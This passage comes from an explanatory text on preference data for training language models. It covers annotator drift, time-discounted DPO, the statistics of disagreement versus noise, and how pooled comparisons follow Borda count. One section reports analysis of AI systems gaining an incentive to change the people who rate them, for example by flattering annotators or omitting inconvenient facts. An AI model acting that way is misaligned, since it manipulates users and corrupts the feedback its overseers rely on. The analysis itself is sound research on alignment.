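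Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight that person gave to each fact about the patients. The further apart two sessions were, the less similar their models were. This suggests some real change, because errors that were equally common in every session would not make the models differ more as the gap grew. But the correlation was only −0.12, and each model estimated eight weights from only 60 noisy answers.

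The people with more consistent answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they thought mattered, which would make their later answers the better guide to their values, or they may have become tired and taken a shortcut, which would make their earlier answers the better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that people's choices alone can't show which explanation is right, however many sessions there are, because choices don't include people's reasons.

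For the 153 people who were inconsistent both in their answers and in their fitted models, predictions also got worse in three of four tests as more time passed since the model had last learned from them. Their values could have been drifting, or they could have been paying less attention in later sessions.

### Giving less weight to old comparisons

Preference datasets can take months or years to collect. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that users' goals shift over such periods as their lives and personalities change, while most methods for training language models assume fixed preferences. For example, a Bradley-Terry model gives a comparison from three years ago the same weight as one from yesterday.

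Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a simple correction. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF that trains the language model on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Their version, non-stationary DPO, lets the score of a response depend on time, and multiplies each comparison's contribution to training by

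$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

Here T is the present, t is when the annotator made the comparison, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a comparison from the latest time step has a weight of 1, one from 14 steps earlier has about half that weight, and one from 99 steps earlier has less than 1% of it. Discounting protects the model from outdated judgments but reduces the effective amount of data. If every time step has the same number of comparisons, 100 discounted steps together have only about as much weight as 20 undiscounted ones.

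For a simplified kind of model, Son and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best possible one. The limit shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times under the usual guarantees for fixed preferences. The proof also sets γ using a known upper bound on how much preferences have drifted, which a developer would rarely have.

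To test the method, they created datasets in which preferences changed on a schedule:

- In one, a first reward model chose the preferred responses up to a certain date and a second one chose them afterwards.
- Another used a reward for helpfulness early on and a reward for safety later.
- A third used survey data on global issues and gradually replaced American opinions with German, Japanese or Brazilian ones.

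The aim was always to predict the final preferences. Ordinary DPO did badly when most preferences had flipped shortly before the end, because nearly all of its data was out of date. Non-stationary DPO beat it by as much as 20 percentage points in such cases. On the survey data, non-stationary DPO was right more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. When preferences had not changed, the two methods did equally well.

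These tests show that discounting works if preferences have shifted and the developer wants the newest ones. They don't show whether real annotators' preferences shift this way, or how fast. None of the simulations involves a person changing their mind. Replacing Americans with Germans changes who is answering, and moving from helpfulness to safety changes the question. In both cases, recording who answered and which question they were asked would be better than discounting, because the old judgments are still correct for the old group or question.

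The test conditions also favoured the method. For the switch from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues chose γ using the date of the change, which a developer wouldn't know. The test without drift used 10,000 labels from a reward model, which always labels the same example the same way. Human labels contain random error, so discarding most of their weight should hurt performance more.

### How AI systems change the people who judge them

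The AI system itself causes some changes in preferences. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different experiences. Random error and ordinary drift should affect each group equally, so a large difference between the group averages probably comes from their different experiences. This comparison works even though nobody can tell which individuals changed.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 944 people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI system or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI system said they would choose one in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

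Most of this gap seems to come from the human conversations. The group sizes implied by the statistical tests show that about 68% of the people assigned to an AI system had wanted one beforehand, so that group's preferences hardly changed overall. Among those assigned to a human, the share who preferred AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. The experiment shows that a single conversation can change what people say they want, but the larger shift was towards humans. Participants answered immediately after the conversation, so the effect may have been brief.

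To look for longer-lasting effects, the same researchers worked with OpenAI on a study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. They assigned people to personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic. People's preferences for discussing personal matters moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

Other studies from 2026 also found changes over repeated use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), over successive sessions, users rated a chatbot as more competent and useful and felt closer to it, whichever version of the chatbot they had. If annotators do the same, a developer who compares early ratings with late ones could mistake familiarity for an improvement in the responses. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people through 12 sessions over three weeks, and its main finding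 is the one in its title. These studies mostly measured how people felt about chatbots and other people, so they don't show how quickly judgments about particular responses go out of date.

A system that learns from people it can also change may come to benefit from changing them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this with what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a system that takes actions, each of which changes the state of the world and earns a reward. The dynamic version adds the person's state of mind, θ, which determines how they evaluate what happens:

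$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

This is the probability of the next state of the world, s, and the person's next state of mind, given the current states and the system's action, a. The action can therefore affect both the outcome and the standard the person uses to judge it.

In one of their examples, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see them. Bob rates the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. By the third step, the sum of the ratings he has given is positive. A system that maximises this sum will change Bob even if nobody designed it to manipulate him, because doing so gives the highest total.

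Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible states of mind. If the system can earn higher average ratings after changing the person than it ever could without doing so, the best long-term plan will always include changing them. Making the system plan only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem, because some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now and reduces the user's trust later, but a system that plans one step ahead ignores the later loss.

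They argue that RLHF can create a similar incentive. Annotators judge a response after reading it, so a response can be chosen because it changed their minds, for example by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient facts. A reward model trained on those choices will give high scores to the same tricks. The argument shows that training rewards such behaviour, but the examples are deliberately tiny and can't show how often real systems learn it.

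### Earlier, current or later preferences

The same numbers could describe someone who hates exercise, is persuaded to try it and comes to love it. Most people would think that influence was good, even though it may seem obvious that the system should go by what Bob wanted at the start. Because the two cases are mathematically identical, choosing between the earlier and later preferences requires judging which changes are good for people, and more data about the preferences can't settle that.

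Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules:

| Whose evaluation counts | Attraction | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Hindsight is often wiser | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The person at the start | The system can't gain by changing the judge | Locks in old preferences |
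| The person they would have become without the system | Allows natural growth | Leaves no room to improve on that path |
| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Prevents manipulation | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Prevents long-term scheming | Still allows clickbait |
| One ideal version of the person | Correct if the ideal is | Someone has to choose the ideal |
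| Every version, each of which must prefer the result to inaction | Makes no version worse off | Often permits only inaction |

Following a person's initial preferences can even produce the influence it is meant to prevent. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

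Non-stationary DPO gives more weight to recent preferences, which is a moral choice as well as a statistical one. If a chatbot has changed what its users want, the method gives the least weight to what they said before the chatbot influenced them. A developer could instead weight old and new judgments equally. This would protect the earlier preferences, but it would also hold people to views they may have had good reasons to abandon.

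People sometimes have views about which changes in their own preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her first request was partly about how the assistant should treat her future preferences, and their framework cannot directly represent such a wish. A dataset of comparisons would record only that Alice used to prefer healthy food and now prefers fast food.

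## Telling the causes of disagreement apart

The 100 annotators who split evenly between two responses might be choosing almost at random, might form two groups with firm, opposite preferences, or might all be indifferent. Saravanan and colleagues prove that votes alone can't distinguish these cases, however many are collected. They also work out what else a developer would have to ask to tell them apart.

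### Three quantities behind one vote count

Count a choice of A as +1, a choice of B as −1 and no preference as 0. In the model that Saravanan and colleagues use, each annotator has a stable disposition, which includes their values, their tastes and their way of reading the task. It fixes how likely they are to give each answer on any one occasion. Write m for a person's average answer over many imagined repetitions, so that someone who picks A 80% of the time and B 20% has an m of 0.6. Write a for the share of occasions on which that person has no preference. Three quantities then describe a population's view of one comparison:

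- **Average direction**, μ, is the average of m. It is 1 if everyone always prefers A, −1 if everyone always prefers B, and 0 if the two sides balance.
- **Persistent disagreement**, τ, is the variance of m between people. It is 0 if everyone has the same leaning and 1 if the population consists of two equal and completely firm camps.
- **The share with no strict preference**, α, is the average of a.

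If the interface demands a choice, the model assumes that people without a preference toss a fair coin. The coin favours neither side, so the chance that a random annotator picks A is (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in this expression, so anonymous forced choices carry information about μ alone. All three explanations of the even split have a μ of 0 and produce identical votes. They differ only in what happens when the developer asks people again or lets them decline to choose:

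| Population | τ | α | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with their earlier answer | Would answer "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone is indifferent | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The people in the top row see some advantage in one response each time they look, but not always the same one, so they would not use a "no preference" button.

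A lopsided vote narrows the possibilities less than one might expect. Someone who has no preference on a share a of occasions can have an m no further from zero than 1 − a, and m² can't exceed that limit either. The average of m² is μ² + τ, so averaging over everyone gives

$$\mu^2 + \tau \le 1 - \alpha$$

For a 70–30 vote, μ is 0.4. The share with no preference could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, and τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84, although they can't both be at their maximum. μ determines both values only when the population is unanimous. No statistical method can narrow these ranges, because two populations with the same μ generate the same data. If a test based on those data wrongly reports two camps in 10% of cases when people are choosing at random, it will miss two real camps in 90% of cases.

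### Why asking the same person twice works

Saravanan and colleagues show that a developer can find τ by comparing two rates of disagreement. The proof needs only the coding of choices as +1 and −1. Multiply any two choices together. The product is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so

$$P(\text{differ}) = \frac{1 - \text{average product}}{2}$$

For two different people chosen at random, the choices are independent and each averages μ. Their average product is μ², and the rate of disagreement is

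$$D_{\text{different}} = \frac{1 - \mu^2}{2}$$

Now take two answers from one person. Each averages m for that person, and if the two answers are independent apart from the person's disposition, their average product is m². Averaging over everyone gives μ² + τ, because a variance is the average square minus the square of the average. The rate at which people contradict themselves is therefore

$$D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1 - \mu^2 - \tau}{2}$$

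Subtracting one rate from the other removes μ:

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

In the earlier example of an even split, different people disagree 50% of the time. If the developer asks all 100 annotators again and 20 of them switch, τ is 2 × (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.6, which indicates a good deal of lasting disagreement and some inconsistency.

Very different groups of 100 people can have a τ of 0.6. In one group, 60 people might have firm preferences, 30 on each side, while the other 40 pick either response with equal probability, so about half of those 40 switch when asked again. In another, all 100 might lean one way or the other and follow their leaning 89% of the time. A developer who wants to personalise would want to know which group they have, because in the first, 40 people have no preference to personalise to. Telling the two cases apart takes many more answers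 from each person, as it did with the three-day retest of chatbot responses.

The repeats also don't determine α, which could be anything from 0 to the upper limit of 0.4 set by the inequality above. The 40 people who switch at random might see a fleeting advantage each time, or they might have no preference and click whatever is nearest.

### Letting people decline to choose

A "no preference" button lets the developer measure α, which is the share of people who press it. The share choosing A minus the share choosing B still gives μ. But the button alone gives little information about lasting differences. If people split evenly between A and B and nobody presses the button, τ could still be anything from 0 to 1, so the developer needs both changes.

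| What the developer collects | μ | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forced choice per anonymous person | Known | Range only | Range only |
| Forced choices, some repeated by the same person | Known | Known | Range only |
| One choice per person, with "no preference" allowed | Known | Range only | Known |
| Both repeats and "no preference" | Known | Known | Known |

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants could say that two responses were about the same, and they did so in 148 of 821 judgments, or 18%. A forced choice would have turned each of those 148 judgments into a preference for one of the two responses. The researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, so the share might be higher in an ordinary dataset.

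The coin toss is the assumption most favourable to forced choices, but real annotators who don't care may not choose at random. Suppose 60% of people have firm preferences, split evenly between two responses, and the other 40% don't care. If three-quarters of that 40% choose the longer response because it looks more thorough, it will win the vote 60–40. The developer would then be wrong even about μ. Saravanan and colleagues show that if the size of this bias is unknown, forced choices no longer determine any of the three quantities.

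A habit of clicking the left-hand response can make indifferent annotators look like two groups with firm, opposing preferences. This happens if a developer shuffles the order of the responses between annotators but keeps it fixed when one annotator repeats a comparison. Indifferent annotators who always click left will then pick the same response twice, about half of them choosing A and half B. Shuffling the order every time makes their choices between A and B random again.

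The "no preference" button has weaknesses too. Someone may press it because both responses are equally good, because one is accurate and the other kind and they can't weigh the two, or because they want to finish quickly. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" would give a count for each answer instead of one total. Asking the same question twice with the button available also helps. If 40% of answers are "no preference", the repeats show whether the same people press it both times or whether everyone presses it now and then. They can also show whether the people who press it often lean towards one response when they do choose.

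### From causes to actions

Saravanan and colleagues turn the two hidden quantities into a rule. The developer sets a threshold for each and then works down the list:

1. If α is above its threshold, ask for richer feedback or have the system abstain.
2. Otherwise, if τ is above its threshold, personalise.
3. Otherwise, average the votes.

The test of the rule used 360 simulated comparisons, with both thresholds at 0.15. A third of the comparisons had small values of both τ and α, a third had a τ of 0.35, and a third had an α of 0.35. All three groups had the same set of μ values, so their forced choices looked alike. Each comparison had 512 anonymous forced choices and between 2 and 64 additional answers of each richer kind.

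With forced choices only, the best strategy was to average everything, which is right a third of the time. Adding repeats identified the comparisons that called for personalising, and adding a "no preference" option identified those that called for more questions, but neither addition alone separated the remaining two groups. Using both recovered all three actions reliably, though not perfectly. Under the model, 64 repeat pairs leave a standard error of about 0.12 in τ. With that much error, a comparison with an even split and almost no lasting disagreement would still cross the threshold for personalising about one time in six.

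The simulation confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about how people behave, since the simulated annotators followed the model exactly. The rule is also open to question. Suppose 30% of people have no preference and the other 70% form two firm camps. The rule sends this comparison back for more questions, because α takes precedence. Saravanan and colleagues defend the ordering as the cautious choice. But if the 30% really are indifferent, the developer could give each camp what it wants without making anyone worse off. The caution makes more sense if the 30% can't compare the responses, which is another reason for having separate buttons for the two cases.

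The theory doesn't determine where to set the thresholds, but much depends on them. If the 18% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* held for each comparison, a threshold of 0.15 would send every comparison back for more questions, and a threshold of 0.20 would send none.

### How many repeats it takes

Saravanan and colleagues also calculate how much data guarantees the right action. Let Γ be the margin, meaning the smallest distance between a true value and its threshold, Q the number of comparisons, and δ the acceptable chance of any mistake. A sufficient number of repeat pairs for each comparison is

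$$n_R \ge \frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\,\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}$$

For a single comparison with a margin of 0.15 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 6,800 repeat pairs (two answers from one person). Similar formulas give about 27,200 single forced choices and 430 answers with "no preference" allowed. Getting 1,000 comparisons right at once would take about 16,600 repeat pairs per comparison.

These numbers are sufficient but far larger than necessary. The proof requires an estimate within half the margin, although anything within the margin would be enough, and it uses an inequality that allows for the worst possible spread of answers. Saravanan and colleagues also give the exact variance, which implies that about 170 repeat pairs would reduce the margin of error for τ to 0.15 if μ is already well known. That is still far too many for a single comparison, since most preference datasets have one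 to five judgments on each.

Developers therefore have to pool comparisons. The identity holds for each comparison, so the average rate of disagreement between people, minus the average rate within people, is half the average τ. Repeating each of 170 comparisons once is about as informative about the average τ as repeating one comparison 170 times is about that comparison's τ. But the average hides differences between comparisons. An average τ of 0.3 might mean moderate disagreement on every comparison, or two firm camps on 30% of them and none on the rest. Grouping comparisons by what is at stake, such as tone, safety or factual accuracy, recovers some of this detail.

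Squaring the average vote on each comparison overestimates μ², especially when there are few votes, because it multiplies every vote by itself as well as by the others, and a vote always agrees with itself. With five votes on an evenly divided comparison, this makes τ too low by 0.2 on average. Counting disagreements only between pairs of different people avoids the problem.

Few datasets on AI responses allow even the pooled calculation. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes repeated judgments, but participants judged responses to their own queries, so no two people judged the same pair and the rate of disagreement between people can't be measured. In MultiPref, four different people judged each pair, but there were no planned repeats to measure how often people contradict their own earlier judgments.

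*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of whether robots can anticipate what particular people want, comes closer. Participants annotated a fixed, randomly chosen set of 20 of its 1,800 scenarios twice, with the scene, question and possible actions unchanged. These repeats give a rough measure of each participant's consistency, but little information about any one scenario. The benchmark gives more consistent participants more weight in the overall result. This reduces noise but also favours people with firm views over people whose preferences are real but mild.

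Where there are no repeats, a developer can look for disagreement that follows people's backgrounds. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) describes a Bayesian model that uses annotators' backgrounds to filter out noisy annotations while preserving systematic differences. On synthetic data, it recovered the true answers better than traditional ways of combining annotations. Its usefulness with real annotators depends on how closely their differences follow the recorded backgrounds. In Li and colleagues' harm ratings, personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variation, so a method that relies on traits could wrongly treat much of the lasting disagreement as noise.

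### When repeats mislead

The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent once that person's disposition is accounted for, which fails when people remember their first answer. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, asked respondents to reproduce an answer they had given about 20 minutes earlier in the same survey. Sixty per cent succeeded, and the researchers estimated that 17 per cent of them did so because of memory. Neither longer gaps within the survey nor a task designed to interfere with memory reduced the effect.

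People who copy their earlier answers look more consistent than they are, which inflates τ. Suppose that in the worked example, 17% of annotators copied their first answer and 20% switched. Without copying, about 24% would have switched and τ would be 0.52 instead of 0.6, which is a tolerable error. But if all annotators were indifferent and repeated their first answers from memory, they would look exactly like two groups with firm, opposing preferences.

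A longer interval reduces copying but gives people time to change their minds, which lowers τ. If two camps are completely firm on any given day but 10% of people switch camps before the repeat, τ comes out at 0.8 instead of 1. This drop looks like random error, and telling the two apart takes at least a third round of answers. Very short intervals also let a passing mood affect both answers, so it gets counted as part of the person's disposition.

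A consistent misreading does the most damage, because it persists however long the gap between ratings. Saravanan and colleagues note that τ includes stable differences in how people understand the task (measurement non-invariance), such as always taking "helpful" to mean supportive. Stable mistakes, like the one about the Sieve of Eratosthenes, also add to τ. A high τ therefore shows that the disagreement will still be there next month, but a developer has to learn why people answered as they did to know whether to personalise.

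### Reviewing the reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) developed a way to tell the causes of disagreement apart in *VARIERR NLI*. They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They chose 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Four trained annotators labelled each item, choosing more than one label if they wished, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation made sense, including their own, without being shown who had written it. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

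One item paired a statement that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each with the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator had said that the claim follows, but on review everyone, including that annotator, rejected the explanation. Another had called the claim a contradiction because the text mentions cents and not dollars. That annotator also changed their mind, since a lowest price doesn't limit the highest, but two of the others found the explanation acceptable.

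| Labels kept | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Different labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| All original labels | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Labels whose authors still accepted them | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Labels that most of the other annotators accepted | 0.69 | 1.28 |

Annotators withdrew 11% of their own explanations. Counting each label once per item, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors by the researchers' definition. But many items still had more than one label after the other annotators had vetted them. The data contained both errors and legitimate differences, often on the same item.

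The method itself produces part of the rise to 0.69, because removing labels that other people reject is bound to increase agreement. The rise to 0.50 is better evidence of real mistakes, because each annotator judged their own work. But annotators could see everyone else's explanations, and some may have deferred to the majority. Self-review also misses problems that other annotators see. Of the rejected explanations for the "neither" label, 60% were rejected by the other annotators but still accepted by the annotator who wrote them.

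Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested how well different methods identify the labels that annotators later withdrew. The 100 labels ranked most suspicious included 35 real errors when the ranking used votes from 100 crowdworkers, 42 when it used votes from the four trained annotators, and 47 when it used the annotators' verdicts on one another's explanations. Picking at random would have found about 15. Most of the advantage over the crowd therefore came from using trained people, and having them read the explanations added a little more. GPT-4, the strongest language model in the test but now long out of date, found 46 when given the explanations.

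The method is slow. The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours, or 20 minutes per item. It may also transfer imperfectly to preferences, because inference has something close to right answers. Colleagues can refute an annotator's claim that a response "names the correct algorithm" if it doesn't, but they can't refute "I like the friendlier tone". That difference is useful to a developer, because reasons that are refuted on review point to error, while reasons that everyone understands but not everyone shares point to taste or values.

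### Whether stated strength can stand in for a repeat

Many interfaces already record how strongly people prefer a response. If strong preferences are more reproducible, a developer could use these ratings instead of repeating comparisons. In the small three-day retest of chatbot responses, people repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, though the gap could have been due to chance.

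Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested the idea on a much larger scale with HelpSteer3, a public dataset of over 40,000 comparisons. Annotators rated each pair from "slightly better" (1) to "much better" (3) in either direction, with no zero. The researchers set one annotator's judgment aside, kept the case if the remaining annotators agreed on a direction, and checked whether the excluded annotator agreed too.

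| Average strength of the remaining judgments | Judgments tested | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 1.5) | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Middle (between 1.5 and 2.5) | 1,864 | 100% |
| High (2.5 to 3) | 2,065 | 100% |

The difference of 3.65 percentage points between the high and low groups is statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 2.98 to 4.32. But 100% agreement among people judging AI responses, as in the high group, is suspicious, and the way the dataset was built explains it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that they collected three to five judgments of each pair, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points. If two annotators each gave response A a score of 2, anyone who preferred B would be at least 3 points away, so the pair would have been discarded. If "differed" means the gap between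 the highest and lowest score, as seems likely, the same holds whenever the other two judgments average more than 1.5. A dissenting vote could remain in the data only where both of the others said "slightly better", and all of the roughly 118 dissenting votes are in the low group.

The filter therefore guarantees the pattern that the test was meant to detect. Strength may well predict agreement, but this result isn't evidence that it does, and a proper test would need the judgments that Wang and colleagues removed. They also removed every pair that any annotator had marked as having no valid response, which was the closest thing in the data to declining to choose.

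Even in a clean test, someone may report a strong preference either because one response is much better or because the comparison is easy, an ambiguity that Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge. In the Bradley-Terry model with varying noise, the chance of choosing A depends on the score gap divided by the noise level, so a gap of 1 with noise of 1 and a gap of 2 with noise of 2 both give 73%. People also interpret the scale differently. In most of HelpSteer3, scores cluster around 2 in each direction, but in the multilingual part they cluster near the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because a different company supplied those annotators, whose judgments were more hedged, or because the prompts were easier. Preference strength is worth recording because it takes only one extra click, but it doesn't replace asking again.

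### A minimal collection design

A developer doesn't need to change the whole dataset. Ordinary single judgments can go on as before, as long as a calibration subset has the following features:

- **Identity and wording.** Record a pseudonymous code for each annotator, the exact question and the order of the responses. Without the code, nobody can match a repeat to the original.
- **Ways to decline.** Offer separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare".
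- **Overlap.** Have at least two people judge each comparison in the subset.
- **Repeats.** Give each annotator about 20 of their earlier comparisons again after several days, mixed in with new ones, and shuffle the order of the responses afresh.
- **Reasons.** Ask for a one-sentence explanation only after the second answer, because writing one earlier would make the first answer easier to remember. Then have annotators review the explanations on comparisons where people differ.

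If declining answers count as 0, τ is the average product of two answers from the same person minus the average product of two answers from different people on the same comparisons. The share of zeros is α.

Fifty annotators with 20 repeats each would supply 1,000 repeat pairs, or 200 for each of five kinds of comparison. The margin of error for the average τ of each kind would be about 0.14, or somewhat more because each person contributes several pairs. If each annotator judges 400 comparisons in all, the repeats add 5% to the work. The review of reasons takes far more work per comparison, so it makes sense to save it for the kinds where τ is high and a consistent mistake could look like a difference in values. If collection lasts months, a third round is worth adding for a few annotators, because some of the switching may come from people changing their minds.

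## What pooling does to conflicting judgments

Most developers collect neither repeat judgments nor abstentions. They pool everyone's choices and fit one score to each response, which in effect ranks the responses by Borda count. When people want different things, this rule can rank one response first even though most people prefer another.

### An election with three responses

Suppose a chatbot could answer a prompt in three ways, A, B and C. Of the people who might judge them, 51% like A best, then B, then C. The other 49% like B best, then C, then A. Everyone is sure of their ranking and makes no mistakes. The table shows how often each response wins.

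| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 51% | 51% | 0.51 |
| B | 49% | | 100% | 0.745 |
| C | 49% | 0% | | 0.245 |

The last column shows each response's Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers it to a random rival. A majority prefers A to each rival, but B has by far the highest Borda score.

If annotators compare every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices also ranks B first, with a score 0.71 above A's, and A's score is 0.80 above C's. The model therefore predicts that 67% of people will choose B over A, when only 49% do. This error occurs because B always beats C, so the model fits a large gap between their scores. Each response has only one score, so raising B relative to C also raises it relative to A. With β at 10, the last stage of training would multiply the odds of B over A by more than a thousand.

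### Why the fit follows Borda count

The proof that Halpern and colleagues give has two steps. Start by raising one response's score slightly. This improves the fit if the response wins more often in the data than the model predicts, and worsens it if the response wins less often. At the best fit no such change helps, so the predicted and actual win rates must be equal:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\right] = \text{Borda}(y)$$

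Here r is the fitted score, σ is the Bradley-Terry formula, and z is a response drawn at random from the pool used for comparisons. A response drawn against itself counts as a tie, which doesn't affect the order. In the example, the model predicts that B wins 67% of the time against A and 82% against C. Both predictions are wrong, but their average, 74.5%, equals B's Borda score.

All responses are also compared with the same pool of alternatives, so a response with a higher fitted score always has a higher predicted win rate. Ranking responses by fitted score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

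The theorem doesn't assume that people choose in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes, so it covers firm camps as well as random error. It does need four other assumptions:

- There is enough data to know the true split on every pair.
- The model can give each response any score, whatever scores the others have.
- Both responses in a comparison come from the same pool, at random.
- The best fit has finite scores.

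No best fit exists if, for example, everyone prefers one response to all the others, because raising that response's score always improves the fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty for large scores, which guarantees a unique best fit that still ranks the responses by Borda count.

The result is older than RLHF. According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation appears in a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry and several others rediscovered it. They all assumed that the win rates really came from a Bradley-Terry model. A 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues came closest to the modern statement, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, showed that DPO also follows Borda count, although it has no separate reward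 model.

If a prompt has only two responses, as in many preference datasets, Borda count and majority rule pick the same winner. They can pick different winners when annotators compare three or more responses to the same prompt. They may also differ, less visibly, when a reward model learns about kinds of response, such as blunt and gentle ones, from comparisons spread over many prompts.

### Majority labels give a different winner

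Many developers first take a majority vote on each pair. In the example, every comparison of A with B then counts as a win for A, as does every comparison of A with C, and B still beats C. A has two wins, B has one and C has none, so the fitted reward puts A first. The vote seems like routine data cleaning, but it changes which response the chatbot learns to give. Ranking options by how many majority contests they win is known as Copeland's rule, which dates from 1951.

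When only one person judges each pair, that person's vote is the majority in the dataset. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects pairwise majorities under this condition. But when the public is split 51–49 on a pair, a randomly chosen person sides with the minority almost half the time. RLHF can therefore match every label in the dataset and still contradict the public majority on many closely split pairs.

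### The case for each winner

B is the first choice of 49% of people and the second choice of everyone else, so nobody ranks it last, whereas 49% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring responses that are broadly acceptable and marking down those that divide people. That is attractive for a chatbot that has to give everyone the same answer.

The case for A is that most people prefer it to B, and that C shouldn't affect the choice between them. C is nobody's favourite, yet A would have won if nobody had written C. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, red second and green third, and two rank red first, green second and blue third. Red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6, although most of the group ranked blue first.

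A defender of Borda count can reply that the third option provides information, since people who rank C between B and A may dislike A more than people who rank A and B next to each other. But the number of options between two responses depends partly on which options the developer happened to include.

Critics also say that Borda count favors bland answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that chatbots may feel like "the safe average" partly because of this voting rule, not only because developers trained them to be safe. This is a prediction from theory, and many other parts of training could have the same effect.

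Shirali and colleagues illustrate the worry with three equally large groups who judge summaries. One group strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers a medium length. The medium summary wins the Borda count, but by their numbers it wins only 50.3% of its comparisons. With the same numbers, even with β at 10, training would raise its odds against either of the other two by only about 14%. Whether people are worse off depends on how much each group cares, which their choices alone don't show.

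### Near-duplicate responses

C comes directly after B in both camps' rankings, so it could be a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. In that case, B overtook A because the developer included a worse copy of B. If the three responses appear equally often, this happens as long as more than 53% of people prefer B to the paraphrase.

C doesn't have to appear often either. If everyone prefers B to C, B leads as long as C makes up more than 2% of the pool. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third response's share of the pool from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. More data doesn't help, because how often each response is sampled determines which ranking the fit converges to.

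Another example uses a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When all five answers were equally common in the pool, Borda count put "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third preference of each political group. A moderate change to the mix of answers produced a different winner, which shows how sensitive the rule is. The survey is an odd case for voting, though, because nobody needs a collective answer to a question about their own next car.

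Near-duplicate responses are common in AI training because a language model produces the responses. Halpern and colleagues point out that its output tends to cluster around a few answers, each of which can appear in many wordings. How many wordings of an answer end up in the pool depends on sampling and filtering, and has little to do with what people want.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard reward fitting is sensitive to near-duplicate responses and proposed a correction. Their method weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the pool, so ten paraphrases of one answer together get roughly the weight one copy would get alone. In a small test with AI-written answers to one prompt and AI models as annotators, adding near-duplicates changed the standard scores significantly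 more than the weighted ones.

Someone still has to decide how to measure the distance between responses, and the guarantee holds only for that measure. It also assumes that people choose nearly the same way when a response changes only slightly. The guarantee wouldn't protect A in the example, because everyone there firmly prefers B to its paraphrase.

### Ranking a response below one that everyone likes less

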